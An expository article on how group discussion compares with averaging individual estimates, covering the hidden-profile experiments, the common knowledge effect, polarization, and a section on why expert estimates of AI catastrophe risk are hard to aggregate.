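# Hidden profiles, group polarization and groupthink in expert deliberation

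## Group judgment against the average of individuals

For about a century, psychologists and forecasters have compared group discussion with averaging individual judgments as ways to get a single answer from several people. Suppose five experts are estimating the chance that a certain dam will fail within ten years. They could meet, share what they know and agree on a figure, or they could write down their estimates without conferring and have someone average them.

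This kind of talk is called deliberation, in which members exchange reasons and evidence before they or the group give a judgment. The clerk's figure represents the average of individuals, which is the mean or median of estimates that people gave separately, without discussion. Sunstein (2005), a law professor, observes in *Group Judgments*, his long survey of this research, that institutions such as legislatures, corporate boards, juries and courts nearly always choose to deliberate. But it is surprisingly hard for a deliberating group to improve on the clerk's figure.

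### Why averaging works

In the best-known case, which Sunstein retells, 787 people at a country fair in England guessed the weight of an ox. The scientist Francis Galton later found that their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the ox's actual weight. In another experiment, students guessed the temperature of their classroom. Their guesses ranged from 60 to 85 degrees and averaged 72.4, which was closer to the true value of 72 than 80 percent of the individual guesses.

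Part of the explanation is plain algebra. Let the estimates be $x_1, \dots, x_n$, their mean $c$ and the true value $\theta$. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It holds because each person's error is the sum of two differences, the estimate minus the mean and the mean minus the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

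Four engineers might guess that 2, 6, 10 and 18 percent of a batch of valves will fail within a year. If 8 percent fail, the guesses are off by 6, 2, 2 and 10 points, so their squared errors are 36, 4, 4 and 100, which average 36. The mean guess is 9, which is off by 1 point. The individual guesses are 7, 3, 1 and 9 points from that mean, so their variance is 35. The squared error of the mean guess, 1, equals the average squared error of the individual guesses, 36, minus their variance, 35.

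A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never does worse, in squared error, than its contributors do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. When misses are measured in points, the gain depends on whether the guesses fall on both sides of the truth, as the engineers' did. Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing. Had the guesses been 12, 14, 16 and 18, the mean would have been 15, wrong by 7 points, which is also how far the engineers would have missed on average. Larrick and Soll found that many people believe an average of two judges is always only as accurate as the average judge.

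The guarantee is only relative, so the mean can still be far from the truth. Sunstein once asked colleagues at the University of Chicago Law School for the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle, which is four million pounds. Their median answer was 200,000 and their mean, because of one wild guess, was 55,790,555. The guarantee held, but the mean was useless as an estimate. The guarantee also covers only the mean. If three people answer 0, 0 and 1 and the truth is 1, the median misses by a full point while the three people miss by two thirds of a point on average. Panels on rare risks often publish medians to keep one wild guess from dominating, so the guarantee does not cover their headline figures.

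For a prediction about the whole procedure, before anyone knows the answer, Page's slides give a companion formula. The expected squared error of an average of $n$ people is

$$B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}$$

where $B$ is the bias that the group has on average, $\mathrm{Var}$ the average variance of a single person's estimate and $\mathrm{Cov}$ the average covariance between two people's estimates. Say that five unbiased experts each have a variance of 100, a typical miss of about 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average has a variance of 20 and a typical miss of about 4.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 60 and the typical miss nearly 8. Bringing in ninety-five more experts with the same correlation only lowers the typical miss to about 7. Averaging does nothing at all about $B$.

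This is why independent estimates matter, although their importance can be overstated. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared a crowd's average with a randomly drawn member, allowing for both bias and correlation, and found that the average is usually still more accurate. They reanalyzed an experiment with systematically biased sports bettors and found that the crowd was not very accurate but still did better than its individual members. They also judged a weighted average almost always preferable to choosing the best member, unless that member can be identified with certainty.

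### What discussion can add and what it can destroy

Averaging combines estimates but not the facts behind them. If one of the five dam experts has seen an inspection report on a cracked spillway, she raises her own figure, and the average rises by a fifth as much. In a meeting, she could tell the others about the report. Discussion can also expose a misread question or a misplaced decimal point. Sometimes the group ends up knowing more than any one member did, because each member had different information.

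How often this happens varies with the task. According to Sunstein, groups do better than individuals on brainteasers and crossword puzzles, where people tend to recognize the right answer once somebody has said it. He reports no significant difference between deliberating groups and individuals on numerical estimates. In a 1920 experiment on telling liars from truthful people, 48 percent of individual votes were right before discussion and about the same share were right afterwards, because roughly as many people had switched to the wrong answer as to the right one.

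The order of estimating and discussing seems to matter a good deal. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017) studied pairs making joint estimates. When the answer had natural upper and lower limits, as a percentage does, pairs who wrote down separate estimates before talking did about as well as simple averaging. Pairs who talked without first writing anything down did worse because they considered a narrower range of answers. The researchers recommend making separate judgments first and then discussing them, mainly to throw out very large errors. Discussion clearly beat the average in some other experiments, including the one Navajas and colleagues describe in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017).

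Discussion can make members' judgments less independent and suppress minority views. Sunstein gives two reasons why people in a group keep quiet. They may take the others' opinions as evidence, so someone whose four colleagues all think a dam is safe may wonder whether he or she has misread the report. They may also fear disapproval, which can silence even people who are sure they are right.

Discussion can also lead a group to the worse option when nobody is timid. Bauer and Haret (2026) give an example from a formal model in *You All Need to Hear This*. Five facts favor option a and four favor option b, so a is better. The nine facts are divided among three people. Ann and Ben each know two facts for a and one for b, while Carla knows one for a and two for b. Before any discussion, the vote is two to one for a. In the model, only people who disagree with the majority speak, and they mention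 only facts on their own side, so Carla shares her two facts for b. Ann and Ben now each know two facts for a and three for b, and they switch. The vote is now unanimous for b, so nobody speaks again, and Ann's and Ben's facts for a never come up.

The reversal depends heavily on the rule about who speaks, and real people also volunteer reasons for what the majority already thinks. Bauer and Haret's main result is more hopeful. In very large groups the reversal tends to be temporary, because enough supporters of a remain to bring out the rest of the evidence in the next round. They found that this varies with how the facts were distributed at the start.

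Deliberation fairly reliably brings people's views closer together and makes them more confident, whether or not they are right. This can mislead anyone measuring its benefit. If the four engineers with guesses of 2, 6, 10 and 18 meet and compromise on 9, their average squared error drops from 36 to 1, and all but perhaps the luckiest seem to have learned a great deal. Yet the clerk would have reached 9 by averaging their guesses, without any meeting. Improvement in the members is therefore weak evidence that discussion helps. To show that it does, the joint answer has to be more accurate than the average of their separate guesses.

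### Three ways to fall short

People who say that a discussion failed may mean different things. They may mean that the group did worse than the average of its members' individual judgments, so the meeting did harm, or that it did no better, so the meeting did not improve accuracy. They may also mean that the group did worse than it could have with all the facts its members held.

The engineers can illustrate all of these. Suppose their initial estimates are 12, 14, 16 and 18, with a mean of 15, and the true value is 8. If they talk and announce 17, they have done worse than the average, and if they announce 15, they have done no better. Now suppose the four of them had test results that, combined, would have pointed to 8, and after talking they announce 12. They have beaten the average by three points but failed to use most of what they knew. So a group can be worth convening even if it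 wastes its members' information.

The same care is needed with yes-or-no questions, where a majority vote takes the place of the average. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, applies to voters who judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and nearly certain to be right if the group is large enough. Three such voters who are each right 67 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 74 percent of the time. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group. So if people's separate information points to the wrong option, a majority vote will choose it too. A group that also picks that option after discussion has missed a chance to correct the error, but it has done no worse than the vote.

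The benchmark is also ambiguous. Sunstein sums up the research by saying that deliberating groups do about as well as their average member or slightly better, and not as well as their best. A footnote to the same passage uses a different standard, describing groups as about as accurate as the mean of their members' judgments. The averaging identity implies that a group that only matches its average member does worse than the mean of its members' separate estimates whenever the members disagreed beforehand, sometimes much worse. The benchmark for the cases that follow is the mean of the separate estimates.

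The data needed to identify these shortfalls often do not exist. Showing that a group did worse than the average of its members, or no better, requires the members' separate estimates from before the discussion, and the true answer. Showing that it wasted information requires knowing who knew what, which an experimenter can arrange but a historian usually has to guess. For each experiment, historical episode and forecasting panel in the sections below, the question is which of the three shortfalls the evidence shows.

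### The vocabulary of failure

Two of the standard terms have to do with facts. Shared information consists of facts that every member knew before the discussion began, and unshared information of facts that only one member, or a few, knew. A hidden profile is a task in which each member's own facts favor a wrong option and only the pooled facts reveal the right one; the classic example is a 1985 experiment in which students chose a student president. The common knowledge effect is the tendency of a fact to weigh more in a group's judgment the more members knew it beforehand. (Game theorists use "common knowledge" for something else, a fact that everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on.)

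Group polarization is the shift of a group, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned. The term does not mean that two camps move apart, as "polarization" does in newspapers. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, attributes the shift to people's concern for their reputation and self-image and to the lopsided stock of arguments in a like-minded group. He distinguishes the group's decision from its members' private opinions afterwards, since both can shift. Experimenters measure extremity on the scale they give participants, for example from −5 to 5, so a shift toward one end does not prove error, because the truth may lie there.

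Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group strives for agreement and neglects to weigh alternatives. In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group misjudge what the others privately believe. In a spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer.

A selection effect could also explain all of these, since a pattern may come from who joined or answered rather than from what happened in the group. A club of worried people may hold worried opinions because the group polarized or because only worried people joined.

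### Why estimates of AI catastrophe are a hard case

Some researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. One person's estimate is informally called their "p(doom)". Studies define catastrophe differently, which changes the estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, but a loss of more than 100 billion dollars could count as catastrophic in that study.

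Nobody can score estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe. The engineers could calculate their individual errors and the error of their average only because they learned after a year that 8 percent of the valves had failed. An existential catastrophe would happen at most once, and a year without one does not refute a forecaster who puts the probability at 10 percent. Without a correct value to compare against, researchers cannot tell whether discussion or averaging produces more accurate estimates.

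Forecasters have track records on nearer questions, and those of superforecasters, who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments on short-range questions, are very good. Whether that skill carries over to more distant ones is unclear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee it on long and vague ones. They discuss the arrival of human-level AI rather than catastrophe, but the difficulty is the same. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A Metaculus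 employee replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stating beliefs as probabilities at least makes it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. That is a fair defense of forecasting AI, though the track record would still be on nearer events.

The pool of experts is also small, and its members often know one another. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that experts are scarce in general and that few know both a field of risk and AI development. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. By the arithmetic above, a hundred experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are hardly better than five.

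Discussion among people who already see things the same way may not help. Minson et al. (2011) found that pairs generally became more accurate when they had to agree on a joint estimate, but long-term dance partners estimating their own competition scores did not. Both partners were too optimistic, so neither could correct the other.

Some researchers who estimate AI risk try to get the benefits of both methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts talk but a formula combines their final estimates. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to forecast alone before they argued, so researchers can see how far discussion moved them.

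## Hidden profiles: the student-president experiment of 1985

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the American psychologists Stasser and Titus tested whether groups use facts that only some members know. They asked students at Miami University in Ohio to choose the best of three hypothetical candidates for student body president, first alone and then in groups of four. Most of the groups faced a hidden profile.

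### Dealing out the facts

Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts, such as his grade average, his hobbies and his position on dormitory visiting hours or local drinking rules. Stasser and Titus classified each fact as positive, neutral or negative, based on other students' ratings of how desirable and important such facts were. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A was therefore the best candidate on the pooled information, but Stasser and Titus noted that this did not make him the correct answer, because a choice of this kind has no agreed test of correctness.

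In 18 of the groups, every member read all 48 facts. In the rest, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that all four members read and two that nobody else in the group had, so the four members together still had all 48. In what Stasser and Titus called the consensus condition, everyone read all four of A's negative facts, but each member read only two of his eight positive ones. They did the opposite for B, so everyone read all four of his positive facts, but each member read only one of his four negative ones.

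| Candidate | Full profile (positive / neutral / negative) | One member's sheet in the consensus condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

A student with this sheet would see two good points and four bad ones for A, but four good points and one bad one for B. If the four members had read their sheets aloud, they would have learned that A had eight good points and that B had as many bad points as good.

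In the conflict condition, Stasser and Titus hid A's strengths in the same way, but two members' sheets favored B and the other two favored C. They expected these groups to do better because they thought people who disagree have to go through the evidence more thoroughly.

The students read their sheets, privately marked a first choice, handed the sheets back and wrote down whatever they remembered. They then went to a nearby room to reach a joint decision. Afterwards, each again privately marked a choice and wrote down what they remembered. The experimenters had warned them that their sheets might be incomplete and that other members might know things they did not.

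### Before and after discussion

The table gives the share of students, and then of groups, who chose A.

| Condition | Members before discussion | Members after discussion | Group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 85% | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Consensus (sheets favor B) | 25% | 20% | 24% (5 of 21) |
| Conflict (sheets split between B and C) | 21% | 17% | 12% (2 of 17) |

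Discussion mostly strengthened members' initial preferences. Support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent in the consensus condition, while support for A rose in the fully informed groups. A third of the students in the fully informed groups had at first preferred B or C, so A's advantage was not overwhelming even with all the information. The conflict condition did not bring the hoped-for improvement, as its groups chose A slightly less often than the consensus groups did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

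The candidate with the most supporters before the discussion usually won. In 47 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, one candidate began with more supporters than any other, and that candidate won in 43 of the 47. The seven hidden-profile groups that chose A all happened to start with at least two members who preferred him, so no lone supporter of A persuaded the rest of a hidden-profile group.

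The memory tests also suggest that members did not pool what they knew. Discussion improved their recall of the winner's positive facts, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not of the winner's negative facts, which they could have learned from one another.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus explain this with a biased sampling model. People in a meeting mention only some of what they know, and a fact has more chances of coming up if more people know it. Suppose each member mentions any given fact he or she knows with probability $p$, independently of the others. A fact that $n$ members know stays out of the discussion only if all $n$ of them leave it out, so it comes up with probability

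$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$, a fact all four members know comes up with probability 0.76, and a fact only one member knows comes up with probability 0.30. In a group of eight, the first probability rises to 0.94 and the second stays at 0.30.

In the consensus condition, this alone is enough to make A lose to B. With $p = 0.3$, a group would on average hear 2.4 of A's eight positive facts and 3.0 of his four negative ones, against 3.0 of B's positive facts and 1.2 of B's negative ones. B comes out ahead even though the calculation assumes that nobody is timid or partisan. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes worked out how good members' memories would have to be for A to win. They assumed that each positive fact added a dollar to a candidate's value, that each negative fact subtracted 50 cents, and that members reported everything they remembered.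 Under those assumptions, $p$ has to exceed 0.58 before A's expected value overtakes B's.

In Stasser and Titus's model, group members are also biased toward mentioning facts that support the option they already prefer. Such facts come to mind more easily, and members tend to expect one another to argue for their favorites. In a hidden profile, this bias and the bias toward shared facts both favor the wrong option, because the shared facts are also the ones behind the members' first choices.

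Groups also treat shared and unshared facts differently once someone has mentioned them. Another member can confirm a shared fact, and the group then tends to accept it, but only the person who mentions an unshared fact can vouch for it. Stewart and Stasser (1995) call this confirmation social validation, and Lightle and colleagues point out that a group may reasonably be wary of claims no one else can check. Repetition adds to the effect. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that a switch from the worse option to the better one was more likely when shared information was not repeated. Groups also tend to favor widely known facts when they estimate numbers instead of choosing among candidates.

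Groups also tend to start with each member saying whom they favor. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested the effect of this habit in four experiments. In the first three, participants who received invented information about their fellow members' preferences were less likely to find the best option than those who received none, because they paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. The British Psychological Society reported a similar result for groups that began by sharing their preferences. Mojzisch told its Digest that 90 percent of group discussions start this way.

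### Failing without a group

These explanations all concern what people say to one another. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) removed the conversation. Participants first got their own information about a hiring decision and then read the minutes of a discussion in which every fact was mentioned. This ruled out both incomplete pooling and pressure to agree. Still, most of the people whose own information had been misleading failed to find the best candidate. A second experiment traced this to how they weighed the evidence, since they judged facts that fitted their first choice to be more important than facts that went against it.

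So even a perfect exchange of information can come too late, once the members have made up their minds.

Lightle and colleagues suspect that the groups failed because members forgot what they had read. They repeated the 1985 design with 24 Ohio State students and paid each of them the full dollar value of the candidate the group chose, so that everyone had the same reason to want the best one. When the students had to give up their sheets before meeting, as in the original, their groups found the best candidate in 2 of 18 tries. When they could take their sheets into the room, they found him in 12 of 12. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Students without sheets could correctly recall only about a third of what they had read.

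The researchers then cut each profile to seven facts, of which each student saw four. Recall improved to 85 percent, and the sampling formula now predicted that groups would choose the best candidate 78 percent of the time. They chose him 35 percent of the time. Lightle and colleagues attributed much of the shortfall to uneven error correction. Students misremembered about 13 percent of their facts. Other members usually noticed errors about shared facts, and groups fixed 124 of 141 of them, but nobody else had the information to correct an error about an unshared fact. In a hidden profile the shared facts favor the wrong candidate, so groups correct errors in the case for him while errors in the case for the best candidate remain. The researchers estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67 percent of the time if they could have corrected both kinds of error equally well.

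A critic could say that the students in Lightle and colleagues' experiment made more mistakes than most, because they had to memorize bare ratings, such as a "negative" for public service, instead of descriptions of people. Lightle and colleagues reply that participants in 1985 probably made even more errors of judgment. I would not put much weight on this reply, because the calculation behind it rests on an assumption they call extreme.

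The two explanations may each fit a different kind of task. Lightle and colleagues gave every fact a dollar value, so students had little room to dismiss an inconvenient fact as unimportant. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants could decide for themselves how much each fact mattered, as can most people who hire someone or judge a risk.

### Twenty-five years of repetitions

Researchers have run versions of the task since then, recently with language models in place of students. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of their shared facts than of their unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Neither result differed between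 groups that met in person and groups that met through a computer.

The meta-analysis also distinguishes coverage, the fraction of the available unshared facts that anyone mentions, from focus, the fraction of the discussion that deals with unshared facts. Groups with more of either decided better, but coverage mattered more. A group could spend most of its time on shared facts and still do well, as long as someone mentioned the unshared ones.

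Smaller studies support this. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise conclude that the problem is too little pooling overall rather than a bias toward shared facts as such. They add that groups sometimes miss the best option even when nothing goes wrong in the discussion, as one would expect if members also weigh the facts with a bias.

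### A missed gain or a loss?

A private vote among students with misleading sheets would usually have picked the wrong candidate too, so the 1985 figures do not show that the students would have been better off not meeting.

Stasser and Titus do not report how often a vote would have picked A, but this can be estimated from the share of students who preferred each candidate before discussion. If groups of four were drawn at random and each group voted, with a coin toss to settle ties, A would win in about 81 percent of fully informed groups, 19 percent of consensus groups and 15 percent of conflict groups. The actual groups, after discussion, picked him in 83, 24 and 12 percent of cases. With about 20 groups in each condition, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

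So the discussions did no better than a vote and wasted information the members had, but there is no sign that they made the choices worse. A hidden profile is poorly suited to detecting such harm, because if only a fifth of the members start out right, the group has little room to do worse. The eightfold gap in the meta-analysis doesn't show whether discussion does harm either, since it compares hidden-profile groups with fully informed groups, not with a vote by the same people.

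In Lightle and colleagues' second experiment, discussion clearly helped. Only 5 percent of the students' first choices were for the best candidate, but their groups chose him 35 percent of the time. Although blind guessing among three candidates would have done about as well, the groups were not guessing. In 93 percent of cases they chose the candidate who came out best, or tied for best, on the checklist they had filled in together. The students earned $17.50 each, and would have earned $26 if their groups had found every hidden profile.

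### How common are hidden profiles?

The experiments cannot show how hidden profiles arise outside the laboratory, because the experimenters decide who gets which fact, but arithmetic shows one condition that must hold. Suppose every fact counts equally and there are more facts for A than for B. If each fact reaches exactly one member, the members' tallies add up to the overall tally, so they cannot all favor B. For every member to favor B, the facts for B must, on average, be known to more members than the facts for A.

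Stasser and Titus give an example with three people, seven facts for A and four for B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each knows two more facts for A that the others do not. Each person therefore has four facts for B and three for A. A majority can go wrong more easily than a whole group, since one member may hold most of the evidence for A.

If facts reach people more or less at random, each person's sample will usually favor the same option as the full set of facts, and a vote is enough. Groups are in danger when the case for the wrong option is old and familiar and the case against it is new or specialized. For example, one of five experts may have read an inspection report that describes a dam's cracked spillway, while the other four know only the dam's long record of safe operation. Such situations surely occur, and they may well be the ones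 in which a meeting matters most. But the 18 percent success rate in the laboratory is not an estimate of how often committees succeed.

Real committees also usually have their papers in front of them, unlike the students. This should help them, and it looks important given Lightle and colleagues' result of 12 out of 12. Lightle and colleagues still think the lesson carries over to work, because limited memory in the laboratory stands in for people's limited ability to process and express what they know on the job.

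Members of real committees often know one another, too. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave a murder case to groups of three. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When the critical clues were unshared, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information.

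Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better in every type of setting they compared. This is an association, and teams may share more because they already work well, but it suggests that the laboratory result is not merely a product of the experiment's design.

### Remedies

Real disagreement is the best-supported remedy. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did significantly better, even if every member was wrong, and better still if one member favored the right candidate. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or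 all three disagreed with one another. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to more intense discussion.

Stasser and Titus had expected this in their conflict condition but did not find it. Memory may account for the difference, since students in 1985 had to keep track of up to 30 facts without notes. In Lightle and colleagues' version with short profiles, 4 of 8 groups found the best candidate when members began divided, compared with 2 of 8 in each round where they began in agreement. In their version with long profiles, none of the 6 divided groups did. These samples are too small to prove anything, but the results are consistent with the memory explanation.

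Appointing someone to disagree has more mixed results. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the hidden profile is stronger. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that a structured advocacy procedure got groups to discuss more information than they did without it.

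Holding back first preferences is easier, and a chair can do it by asking for facts before opinions. The measure follows directly from Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments on early preferences. It cannot undo preferences that members have already formed in private, which is the problem Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt identified.

Assigning expert roles helps address the problem that nobody can vouch for unshared information. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, had three-person groups solve a murder mystery. Unshared clues came up more often when the whole group knew who had extra information about which suspect. Telling only the experts was not enough, probably because listeners who know that a colleague is the specialist have reason to believe a claim that nobody else can confirm. Lightle and colleagues object that an expert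 can still misremember, and that other members will have no way to catch the error. They prefer some duplication of effort, so that at least two people know each important fact.

Changing the question can also help. Hollingshead (1996), in *The Rank-Order Effect in Group Decision Making*, found that groups did better when they had to rank all the options than when they only had to pick the best one. Ranking forces a group to discuss options it would otherwise drop early. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, individuals who listed and organized all the information about each option were more likely to identify both the best and the worst one, so some of the benefit seems to come from recording the information in an organized way, not from the conversation.

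Hidden profiles remain difficult even with these measures. Nicholson (2019), in *Moving the Frame Forward*, notes that the task has stayed hard despite many attempts to improve performance, and that most of these attempts targeted the group, although the problem often starts with each member's first choice. Nicholson tested an exercise based on the premortem, in which people imagine that their decision has already turned out badly and work out why. Nicholson reports that the exercise improved the decisions of both individuals and groups.

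## The common knowledge effect in numerical estimates: groups that guessed grades

The groups in the 1985 experiment had to pick a candidate, but many committees have to produce a number, such as a cost, a date or a probability. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, tested whether facts known to more of a group's members also carry extra weight in numerical judgments.

### Estimating grades alone and together

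In the study, three-member groups read short descriptions of students and estimated each student's grade in a course, first individually and then by agreeing on a joint estimate. The descriptions consisted of separate facts, which psychologists call cues because a judge has to infer the grade from them. All three members saw some of the cues, and only one member saw each of the others. Unlike the choice of a student president, a grade has a correct answer, and each group's joint estimate could also be compared with the mean of its members' first estimates.

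Cues that all three members had read influenced the groups' estimates more than cues that only one had read. The groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' separate estimates, even though each group had more information than any one member. The members were not aware that the number of them who had read a cue affected how they used it.

Gigone and Hastie also looked into where the effect came from. The logic of their test can be written as two regressions. The first predicts the group's estimate $G$ from the cues:

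$$G = a + \sum_c b_c x_c$$

Here $x_c$ is the student's value on cue $c$, and $b_c$ is how far the group's estimate moves when that value rises by one unit. The common knowledge effect appears as a larger $b_c$ when all three members knew the cue than when only one did. The second regression adds the mean $M$ of the members' separate estimates:

$$G = a + dM + \sum_c b_c x_c$$

Once Gigone and Hastie controlled for the members' own judgments, it no longer mattered how many members had known a cue. If the discussion itself favored shared cues, those cues would still have had an advantage, because the group would have relied on them more than its members' first estimates already did.

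So the effect seems to arise before anyone speaks. A cue changes only the estimates of people who have read it. If all three members have read it, their mean estimate moves as far as the individual estimates do, but if only one has, the mean moves a third as far. The group then settles close to the mean, so the cue has about the same weight in the group's estimate as in the mean.

Under the sampling formula, the problem arises in conversation, where shared facts come up more often. Rothmund (2011) treats this as a separate failure from the one in the grades experiment, where groups gave little weight to what came up and mostly negotiated how much each member's first judgment should count. The experiment did not detect any extra advantage for shared cues from the discussions, but it may have missed a small one.

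### A fact known to k of n members

Suppose that someone who knew every cue would start from the typical grade $g$ and adjust it by $w_c x_c$ for each cue, where $x_c$ now measures how far the student is from average on cue $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight the cue deserves. A member who has not seen a cue makes no adjustment for it. If $k_c$ of the $n$ members know cue $c$, the mean of their estimates is

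$$M = g + \sum_c \frac{k_c}{n}\, w_c x_c$$

A group that reports its mean therefore gives each cue $k/n$ of its proper weight.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Faye are guessing a student's grade, and the typical grade is 75 points. All three know that she often misses class, which lowers their guesses by 6 points. Only Dora knows that the student has an excellent school record, which adds 6 points. Only Emil knows that she enjoys the subject, which adds 3, and only Faye knows how many hours she studies, which adds 6. Dora and Faye guess 75 and Emil guesses 72, so the mean is 74. Someone who knew all four facts would guess 84.

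All three estimates are too low, so no compromise between 72 and 75 can reach 84. To reach it, the group would have to add up everyone's adjustments instead of splitting the difference, which would take it well above its highest estimate.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose one of five panelists knows a fact that justifies an estimate of 25 percent, and the other four, who do not know it, say 5 percent. The mean is 9 percent, so the fact has raised the panel's estimate by 4 points when it should have raised it by 20. The table shows how the mean changes as more panelists learn the fact.

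| Panelists who know the fact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |

The fact doesn't affect the median until three panelists know it, and then it has its full effect. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives about 7 percent when one panelist knows the fact. The fact still gets a fifth of its weight, but on the log-odds scale.

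A panel could defend the figure of 9 percent if it doubted the fact. If the four gave their colleague a one-in-five chance of being right, and would otherwise stay at 5 percent, they should report 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 percent. But averaging bases this discount only on the share of members who know the fact. A panel of ten with one informed member would report 7 percent, whether the fact was a rumor or a signed inspection report.

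### Whether discussion added anything to averaging

Gigone and Hastie's later guide to measuring how well groups judge, *Proper Analysis of the Accuracy of Group Judgments* (1997), concludes that groups excel only under limited conditions. It cites a 1982 review by Hill, who found that groups perform at about the level of their second-best member on most tasks.

Averaging the members' guesses can be even more accurate. In the example of the four engineers and the valves, the second-best guess was off by 2 points and the mean by 1. In his course notes, *Group deliberation*, Collins summarizes the 1997 paper as finding that groups tend to be more accurate than their typical member and less accurate than their best one. A group that reported its mean would often fit that description.

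In *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy*, Lavery, Franz and colleagues (1999) asked 39 three-person groups to estimate the probability that each of 36 hypothetical high school dropouts would return to school. Nine pieces of information described each dropout, some shared by all members and some divided among them. For some dropouts, the researchers distributed this information so that members would start with inaccurate estimates, as in a hidden profile. In those cases, a group's accuracy was unrelated to how much unshared information it discussed. Accuracy depended on how good the members' estimates had been before the discussion, which served mainly to combine them into one number.

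A year earlier, Winquist and Larson, who also worked on this study, had found that discussing unshared information did help groups choose between two professors. The results may differ because one task asked for a choice and the other for a probability, but the number of judgments could also explain the difference. A group that has to judge 36 dropouts may well settle for the middle of its members' estimates and move on, while a panel that spends a whole day on one probability might use its members' facts better.

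In *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, a draft with preliminary results, Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016) looked for questions on which sharing reasons would help. They divided about 300 University of Chicago students into teams of three and had them answer each question three times. In some teams the members had no contact, in others they saw one another's estimates after each round, and in the rest they also read one another's reasons. The most accurate individuals won prizes of $100.

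The researchers picked most of the questions because they expected teammates to know different things. One was the number of stations on Chicago's elevated railway, since students use different parts of it. Another was the height of the tallest building in the world, which requires knowing both which building is tallest and how tall it is.

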